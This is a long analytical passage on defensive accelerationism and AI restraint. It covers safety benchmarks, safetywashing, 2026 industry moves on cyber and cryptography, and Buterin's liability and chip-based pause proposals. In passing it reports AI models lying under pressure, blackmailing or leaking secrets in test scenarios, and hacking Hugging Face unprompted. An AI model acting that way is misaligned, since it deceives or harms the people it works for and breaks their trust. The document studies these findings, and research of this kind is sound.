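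*Which Future?* gives a more basic reason for the difficulty, which is that a deep enough understanding of nature can be used for defence or offence. Someone who learns what makes a virus spread more slowly, for example, has usually also learned what makes it spread faster. The mathematician John von Neumann similarly wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". If this is right, the zero-offence reading would forbid much basic science.

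But the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Nielsen easily classified fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. The sign is usually clear for a finished product with one narrow use, and least clear for basic research and general-purpose tools. A critic of d/acc can point out that a builder with money at stake will tend to choose the flattering answer whenever the sign is unclear. A defender can reply that plenty of clear cases remain, and that someone who misjudges a hard case may have made an honest mistake.

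### The academic account

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) begin with climate change, where low-emission technologies have helped to curb the harm from older ones. They propose doing the same for other risks. Governments and funders would consider all the technologies that affect a specific risk and try to change the order in which those technologies arrive. They might delay or halt some while favouring three other kinds. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power station. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes do its job with less risk.

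Differential development works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, which is a modest claim and probably the right one, given the risk sign problem. Their revised paper is more modest than the first version, calling differential development a "consideration" rather than a "responsible innovation principle". They now present it as one way to come up with policies, which people should then judge on wider grounds, so it cannot be used to certify a project as responsible.

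Sandbrink and colleagues treat slowing technology differently than Buterin's first essay does. They mention delaying or halting dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, and they expect the idea to inform both regulation and research funding.

Sandberg, who helped write that paper, considers in his own chapter the objection that order cannot matter if people will eventually invent everything. He replies that the harm a danger does depends on what people already have when it arrives. Long sea voyages did not have to come before vaccines, for instance, and if vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. Some inventions also go a very long time without investment, so there is often room to change the order.

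Sandberg also looked at past attempts to ban or control technology. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is so easy to copy. A ban on blinding laser weapons has done better. States agreed to it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he studied was completely effective, so he thinks speeding up helpful technologies deserves more investigation.

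So the preference for building that critics notice in d/acc also appears in academic work, where the stated reason is that bans don't stop everyone. That reason is weaker than it looks, because an imperfect ban, like the door locks in Nielsen's comparison, can still give people years to prepare.

### The case for restraint

Advanced AI is a mixed case under Sandberg's conditions. Many people want it, and many companies and governments have a say in it. But it is expensive and visible, because the most advanced work needs huge amounts of computing power from what Carlsmith calls "a very specific supply chain". He thinks this gives some leverage to anyone who wants capability restraint, his term for limiting how fast AI grows more powerful so that safety work can keep up.

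One company can slow down alone if it is ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to work on safety, but it gains only as much time as its lead. Slowing everybody down takes an agreement or a law. Carlsmith thinks laws within a country are a natural remedy, though he is fairly pessimistic about their prospects. He thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should first have to satisfy a neutral third party with a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He finds the international problem much harder, because no world government exists to enforce such a rule and creating one would itself be dangerous.

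Carlsmith uses a simple game to answer the common objection that restraint is pointless because a rival country will race ahead regardless. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is sure to race, you have good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 50 percent, and winning may well not be worth that. Each side then does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to race or for both to wait. Assuming that the rival will race can therefore help bring about the outcome where both do.

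Carlsmith chose those numbers to illustrate the logic, and he admits that the game changes if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side may race whatever the other does. He also takes the risks of restraint seriously. International controls could concentrate power, which is the danger Buterin most wanted to avoid. They could also give an advantage to authoritarian states, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith still wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow down if the evidence shows they must, but he disagrees with campaigners who would abandon technical safety research to work almost entirely on restraint. Under the pace reading, a d/acc supporter would have to take a similar position, continuing to build defences but also wanting a way to slow offence whenever defence fell behind.

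## Whether defensive AI can be told apart from AI in general

Some of the technologies on Buterin's list are clearly defensive. An air filter removes germs from a room whoever installs it. Terrorists could use one in a laboratory to avoid catching their own disease, but that advantage is small compared with the benefit of clean air in every school and hospital, and no number of filters would help anyone design a worse germ.

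Formal verification is nearly as clear a case. An engineer states exactly what a program must do and constructs a mathematical proof that the code always does it, and a computer checks every step. A proof that a web server never reads outside its own memory rules out a whole class of break-ins and gives attackers very little they can use. The weak point is the statement of what the program must do. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) pointed out that machine-checked proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that it often takes a human expert to check the formulation. Someone might prove that a program checks every password correctly but forget to require that it keeps the passwords secret. People would then be less safe than they believed, though nobody could use the proof to attack them.

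An AI model that writes such proofs is harder to classify, because the mathematical and programming skills it needs also help people break ciphers and write malicious code.

### Why AI is harder to classify

A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Dual use extends well beyond computer security. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor also helps people do harm. Developers can train a model to refuse attackers, but a security tester and an attacker may type the same request. Whether such a model is defensive therefore depends mostly on who can use it and how well its safeguards work, and a company can change both without changing the model's abilities.

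Defence also seems to need very capable models, because defenders want to find each flaw before attackers do. By this reasoning, putting defence first means building the most capable model first, which AI companies were already trying to do. The argument is sound for discovering unknown flaws but much weaker for the rest of the work, which is writing fixes and getting millions of people to install them. For example, a hospital that runs ten-year-old software needs money and a technician more than it needs a stronger model.

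The companies that build AI models also tend to decide whether they are safe enough. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They can check whether its safeguards work as described, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a new model will help defenders more than attackers.

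Nobody has agreed in advance what counts as defensive, so a company can build a model and then look for protective uses. Even safety tests involve a judgment about what matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2, because GPT-5, unlike GPT-2, can help with weapon design.

### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle part of the argument in *Safetywashing* by examining whether common tests of AI safety measured anything apart from how capable a model was. If a test measures only capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

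They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, put them on the same scale, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8 percent of the variation. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, scored so that a higher number meant greater safety. The correlation is 100 percent when two rankings are identical, near zero when they are unrelated, and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of their results.

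| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (researchers use it to study how people could supervise advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get round its refusals | −42.8% |
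| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, an ordinary capability test should have a correlation of about 84 percent with the capability score, because the score captures 70.8 percent of the variation in those tests' results and the square root of 0.708 is about 0.84. TruthfulQA's correlation is 81.2 percent, so it measures general capability almost as well as the tests designed to do so. Around half of the safety tests in the study were closely tied to capability.

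Ren and colleagues also explain how such a mix-up can happen. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, adds the error in the model's confidence to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. If a model is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*, the score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. A weak model that is right 60 percent of the time and states 60 percent confidence scores 0.24. A strong model that is right 95 percent of the time but always states 100 percent confidence scores 0.05, which is much better even though the model is overconfident. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, whereas a measure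 of the confidence error alone correlated with it at only 20.1 percent.

The study describes three ways safetywashing comes about. People assume that work by a famous safety researcher must be safety work, companies want to look responsible, and scientists describe their projects in terms that please grantmakers. Only some of this requires bad faith, so the study fits the weak version of the charge against d/acc better than the strong one. It shows that safetywashing would be easy, but offers much less evidence about how often it happens. In its clearest named example, Google DeepMind reported results on a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on the test had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

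A safety test with a high correlation can still be useful, since people are better off with an AI system that avoids misconceptions. But the correlation means the property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so nobody needs to speed up AI in the name of safety to get it. The results on weapons knowledge show that a larger model can also become more useful to somebody who wants to start a plague, even as it scores better on half the safety tests.

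### What later tests found

Later researchers designed tests to separate a model's behaviour from its knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this for honesty. They asked a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else, such as a request for a misleading press statement. If the two answers conflicted, they counted the second as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate answers (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but to be less honest under pressure (−59.9 percent). In a wider set of 30 models, most of those shown lied more than a third of the time.

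Other tests have given mixed results, though few suggest that safety simply follows from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about applying human rights to people's real circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 lower on safety. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models acted more safely on long computer tasks, especially models from companies that keep their systems closed. It suggests safety training as one likely reason. If so, some of the apparent benefit of capability comes from work those companies chose to do.

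The most careful check also gives reason for caution about all these numbers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models through four safety tests for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. One test asks a model to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently. With seven models, the researchers had seen an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

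Wang and colleagues also compared the models' general knowledge with their behaviour on separate tasks. More knowledgeable models completed more ordinary tasks (+0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. In a larger group of 40 models, the negative relationship between knowledge and safe behaviour mostly faded, from −0.44 to −0.16. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one company to another, which suggests that a company's training affects safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reports that safety training reduced models' vulnerability much more than general progress would predict.

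This partly answers the criticism that AI safety work is just AI work under another name. Researchers can measure some kinds of safety separately from general capability, and companies can improve them separately. It also weakens the case for general acceleration that rests on smarter models being safer. But a model can pass all these tests without being defensive in the d/acc sense. An honest model that refuses to help criminals may still speed up the development of its successor, which someone else may use less carefully.

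### Defence first in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI do not use the d/acc label, and their very powerful private models fit awkwardly with d/acc's emphasis on decentralization. But during 2026 both companies tried to give defenders a head start with dangerous capabilities, which is roughly what a serious supporter of d/acc would ask of an AI company. Their conduct therefore helps show whether a developer has to give anything up to put defence first.

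Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. OpenAI did something similar in September with Astra, which it said had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly while initially limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Both companies gave up some sales for a time but kept the models, which they would have had to give up under the zero-offence reading of "differential".

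Restricted access did produce useful results. Using Mythos, researchers at Anthropic found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither discovery affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", or codebreaking. The world is replacing its old codes with new ones, and a weakness does little harm if somebody finds it before people depend on the code. Green's optimism was conditional on AI not breaking the replacements too.

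### The PHP flaws

The flaws in PHP made a harder case because people already depended on the programming language, which runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, Calif, a security company using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked out how such flaws could let an attacker take over the machines that run PHP.

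According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), a small group then kept the secret for about ten weeks. The fix involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. The secrecy broke down near the end, when reference numbers for the flaws appeared on forums and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own attack. PHP's maintainers released the fix on 21 October, and website operators around the world took their services offline as a precaution.

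OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Whittaker judged that the defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because an attack that doesn't happen looks much the same whether people prevented it or it was never likely.

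A d/acc supporter can fairly call this a success. The group used AI to find the danger, kept it quiet while engineers worked, and had a patch ready when it became public. However, nobody had known how to exploit the 2024 bugs until researchers used AI to work it out, so AI produced the attack as well as the warning. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) noted that AI had also helped defenders test the patch, and might now help attackers find unpatched servers. Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the bugs were.

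Calif and OpenAI gave up immediate credit, but they received a great deal of it ten weeks later. Keeping the secret was responsible, but ordinary security researchers do the same, and OpenAI didn't have to hold back a model to do it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models they use internally, to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks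 on widely used cryptography.

They said they did this work because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". Unlike the PHP engineers, people can protect themselves here without learning what is wrong with the old encryption standards, by moving to newer ones that rest on different mathematics. The companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. The protection is still incomplete. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, for instance, someone who has recorded old messages may be able to read them later, however quickly everyone switches.

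Keeping encryption flaws secret disadvantages everyone who isn't told about them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. It also noted that on 2 December the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement by the agency and two other federal bodies had found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't judge which description is closer to the truth without knowing which algorithms are weak.

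The objection is especially awkward for d/acc because Buterin wanted better defences partly so that people would have less need to trust a few powerful institutions, and here the defence works only if people trust three of them. Publishing the attack would have been worse. But this case shows that d/acc's defensive and decentralizing aims can conflict, and that a company can pursue one while abandoning the other.

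The two companies probably gave up more here than OpenAI did over PHP, because they held back research that would have made their scientists famous and took on an expensive change to their own systems. But the move also protects the companies, and neither announced that it would stop building models with this ability.

### A pause and a delay

Anthropic came closer to restraint on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment.

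In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued for slowing progress in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which is very close to the pace reading of "differential". Most people who use the word "defensive" don't commit themselves to a principle that strong, and these steps are a chance to see what it means in practice.

The release pause is a binding constraint in that Anthropic loses money by not selling a new model to the general public while the pause lasts. The pause may well protect people, too, by keeping the model out of criminals' reach. But Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough, and in the meantime it can keep building stronger models and using them itself.

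The training delay is a constraint on building, and it seems to achieve very little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six-week delay, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when the run begins.

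A six-week delay to a company's main product is normally costly in a race, so the cost of a constraint is a poor guide to its effect. Even the cost is uncertain in this case. Parekh (2026) mentioned in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think the company had made a ruinous sacrifice.

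In the same essay, Anthropic made a smaller promise that may matter more. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if the company kept doing this while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait has a larger effect than the longer training delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure isn't an independent check on Lifland's.

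These forecasts depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has yet been able to test them against events. Even so, they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the training delay to gain months. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses six weeks to fix serious security or alignment problems. A company that practises stopping may also find it easier to stop for longer, a point Lifland made about the 14-day wait. Lifland called Amodei's essay as a whole a step in the right direction.

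Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thought that the driver should stop and that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own wait, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. Such a law would take these decisions away from the companies building AI, including his own.

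### Protecting people or justifying the capability

Defenders of these companies can point to people the companies have made safer. As far as anyone knows, website owners received a fix for PHP before criminals had a working attack. Engineers learned that HAWK was weak before they relied on it. Banks and governments now have a reason to replace vulnerable encryption sooner. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, adversaries could still find the weaknesses that a careful company refuses to look for.

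Amodei makes a broader version of this argument. He says Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers will push rivals to copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that it works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

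Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees that concession as the central problem, because Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example and its rivals copy the racing as well as the example. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, since even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

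Critics can also point out that some of the companies warning about AI-enabled attacks were building the models that made those attacks easier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter in August warning that organizations had a "limited window" to prepare for attacks by people using AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's own models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, without any criminal getting hold of the technology. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner.

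The warning may still be sincere. A company may believe, perhaps correctly, that its rivals would build the same thing anyway. But as in Carlsmith's game, that belief can help cause the race.

The value of a head start for defenders depends on how soon attackers would otherwise have gained the same ability. Suppose a company's work gives defenders ten weeks to make repairs before attackers catch up. If attackers would have gained it on their own a few months later, with no warning to anyone, those ten weeks are well worth having. If they would have needed another five years, during which people would have replaced much of the old software, the work has left defenders with far less time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that anybody with a strong enough model could find them. Their separate discoveries are much weaker evidence of how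 soon anybody else would have had such a model if both companies had moved more slowly.

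## What Buterin added to separate d/acc from unconditional techno-optimism

Buterin rejects the argument that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do. Since his first essay, he has tried to explain what d/acc requires besides good intentions, mostly in *d/acc* (January 2025). It explains why each part of the name matters and answers critics who asked how he would slow anything down.

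### What each part of the name does

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described three drawings from his first essay. In the drawing of the accelerationist view, a bear chases the traveller along a single road to a bright castle, so the only danger is going too slowly. In the drawing of the pessimist view, the road leads to a dark castle and there is no bear. Buterin's own view is drawn with a bear and a fork in the road. He disagrees with people who would stop, because he thinks stopping is dangerous, but he differs from Andreessen in holding that the choice of road also matters.

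In the 2025 essay, he made the same point by removing one part of d/acc at a time. Without "defensive", he wrote, it becomes a decentralized e/acc. Spreading AI widely may prevent one group from ruling the world, but where attacking is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody offers to protect them and then never gives up power. Spreading AI also doesn't stop AI systems collectively from becoming more powerful than humanity.

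The interview contains another reason to doubt that rival AIs will keep each other in check. An AI that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead if all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, but its lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. With d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², for instance, it is 83 percent ahead by the time its rival has grown fivefold. Buterin's worst case was a sudden discovery that lets one AI find every other improvement before anybody else and take over.

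Buterin argued that without the "decentralized" part of d/acc, people who want safety tend to favour central control. His extreme example was Bostrom's "freedom tag", an imagined device that everybody would wear to continuously upload video and sound for machines to interpret. He objected that central authorities are often the source of the danger. During Covid, he wrote, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a lasting political backlash. He added that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, a claim scientists still dispute.

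Buterin argues that without "acceleration", people lose the benefits of growth, and those who secretly break the limits get ahead. He admitted that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation so far, but wrote that such strategies "cannot work forever". This is the weakest of his three arguments, because restraint can be useful without lasting forever, and his own soft pause would last only a year or two.

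These arguments distinguish d/acc from unconditional techno-optimism. Andreessen left the choice of technologies to the market, whereas Buterin told his readers to "not just build whatever" and to build things that keep people safe even if the wrong people, or the wrong AIs, are in charge. But this is still advice about what to build, and he needed rules to restrain people who ignore it.

### Liability

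Buterin asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be five years away. He was wary of rules that fit only today's technology, which was his main complaint about SB 1047. The bill used training cost to identify dangerous models, and shortly afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from safety rules by default.

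Liability avoids the first problem because it applies to whoever causes harm, whatever technology they use. Buterin considered four groups who might have to pay.

Buterin thought liability for users gave people the best incentives. Users would want what he called "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that respond to a person, and would avoid systems that act on their own. Developers would also have less reason to keep their models secret or refuse service to whole countries. Most individuals couldn't pay for a disaster, but Buterin argued that the average customer of an AI developer is larger than an individual. A bank, for example, will demand a safe AI system if it might have to pay for the system's mistakes.

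Buterin would also hold deployers and developers liable, so that someone with money has a reason to be careful. The usual objection is that liability doesn't work for open-source models, which anyone can run or alter. He thought this problem was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed.

He described the general principle as a "tax" on control. People are free to build things they don't control, but if they keep control, the law can require them to use part of it, say 20 percent, for public purposes. This approach is sensible for a dominant payment system but risky for a dangerous AI model, because the developer can escape the tax by publishing the model, which nobody can undo.

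Buterin's most original suggestion was to make people liable for equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking it. Suppose a laboratory owns a machine that makes DNA, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that an AI will hijack it and do $1 billion of damage to other people. Better security would cost $2 million a year and halve that chance, preventing an average of $5 million of damage a year. But the laboratory has little financial reason to buy the security unless it has to pay for the damage.

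Even then, the rule works only if the laboratory can pay. If its assets are worth $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so better security saves it only $500,000 a year on average and it won't spend the $2 million. Compulsory insurance would help with damage of this size, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, and there might be nobody left to bring or answer a claim. Liability is therefore a good way to get hospitals and power companies to fix their computers, which is a goal of d/acc, but a poor answer to the critics worried about extinction.

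Buterin acknowledged that liability wouldn't restrain militaries or anybody else above the law. He also warned against imposing it everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small inventors from trying anything.

### The soft pause

If he became convinced that the world needed "something more 'muscular'" than liability, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. A simple version would require owners to register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is. His more advanced version uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It would work like this:

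1. Manufacturers build a secure component into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, sign a message allowing chips to run.
3. Each chip checks the signatures and keeps running for another week only if it has all three.
4. If one body refuses to sign, the chips stop.

The signatures aren't tied to particular chips, so the three bodies have no practical way to authorize some chips without authorizing all of them. Signatures issued for a hospital's chips in Lyon would also work for an army's chips in Nevada. Buterin suggested that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would stop the three bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favoured user.

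This is why he thought military exemptions would be harder to arrange. A legislature that orders companies to shut down their data centres can exempt the armed forces by adding a sentence to the law. Under the chip scheme, the armed forces would need different chips, which inspectors might find. But a government with its own chip factories could still make chips without the component, and anybody could keep using old ones.

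The scheme is strongly biased towards stopping, because any one of the three bodies can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in any year would be about 14 percent. A grace period would reduce that risk but also delay a deliberate pause.

Timing is a bigger problem, because only new chips would have the component. Suppose the world's industrial AI computing power doubles every year, every chip made from today has the component, and old chips stay in use. Half of the computing power could then be switched off after one year, 90 percent after 3.3 years, and 99 percent after 6.6 years. If superintelligence is five years away, someone who waits two years to be convinced will probably act too late. Buterin pointed out that merely being able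 to pause would do developers little harm. That is a good reason to install the components before deciding whether to use them, and it makes his preference for trying liability first hard to defend.

Buterin also wanted the limits to apply equally to everyone. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its computers. Buterin thought this might combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power, and he preferred the hard work of getting countries to cooperate.

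Buterin valued an extra year or two highly because he thought a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. That seems optimistic, although scientists did develop Covid vaccines within a year. But he called both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expected that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years.

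### Paying for defence

The time would go into the defences on his original list. An AI that wanted to take over might hack computers, release an engineered plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust each other. Buterin proposed cyber, biological and information defence, respectively, against these threats.

Defensive technology needs funding, and Nielsen had objected that markets supply too little safety. In the 2025 essay, Buterin offered "deep funding", a way to divide money among projects that benefit everybody. People are bad at judging how much a project is worth to humanity. In one famous study, they offered roughly $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same for 200,000. Under deep funding, jurors therefore answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the models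 that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

This could direct money towards obscure but important software that popularity contests overlook. However, it divides existing money without raising more, so it only partly answers Nielsen. It also doesn't take money away from harmful projects, something Buterin had found very difficult to do at Gitcoin.

### How much delay he would accept

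Buterin has since defended his views against opponents on both sides. In August 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who wants a pause in AI development. In 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on a16z crypto's show.

According to Coinlive, Buterin told Verdon that he didn't oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, but thought reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He considered that four-year delay worthwhile, but would find a 400-year delay unacceptable.

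A rough calculation shows why somebody might accept a four-year delay to AGI but not a four-hundred-year one. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, 240 million people, or about 3 percent of those now alive, would die because of a four-year delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 3 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if AGI would save fewer people. With a four-hundred-year delay, everybody now alive would die before AGI arrived. In the 2024 interview Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9 percent, so removing about a third of that danger would be enough to justify a four-year delay.

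Buterin clearly disagrees here with Andreessen, who counted deaths from delay but not from haste. But Buterin also doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path. Preferring a slower path doesn't restrain anybody without some way to get onto it, and his main proposal for that is the soft pause. Verdon's doubt, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, was that the decentralized systems Buterin favours might be too slow and fragmented to matter.

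### Racing by the "good" companies

Buterin's sharpest criticism of AI companies came in an argument with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticized people who think that a worried AI company or employee must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" even if everybody else keeps racing. Alexander preferred a global pause but wanted to keep a fallback he called Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment would get as far ahead as possible, then agree to pause among themselves when AI was close to superintelligence. They would use their lead for safety research and release the result just before less careful rivals caught up.

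On 28 November Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared Plan C with a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur that he found "openly domineering and jingoistic". He wrote that Plan C was much more thoughtful, but that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In his view, both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do.

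Buterin used one of Alexander's old ideas against him. Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thought Plan C lacked this asymmetry because a company doesn't have to be good to race, and its rivals may be just as sure that they are the good ones.

Buterin's comparison goes a little too far, because Plan C includes a pause on the brink of superintelligence and open jingoism doesn't. But outsiders can't tell whether a company will keep its promise to pause until that moment, when it will have the most to gain from breaking it.

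EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported a related argument from the essay. If several safety-minded laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The pressure to keep a lead would then encourage secrecy and lead each laboratory to trust fewer people.

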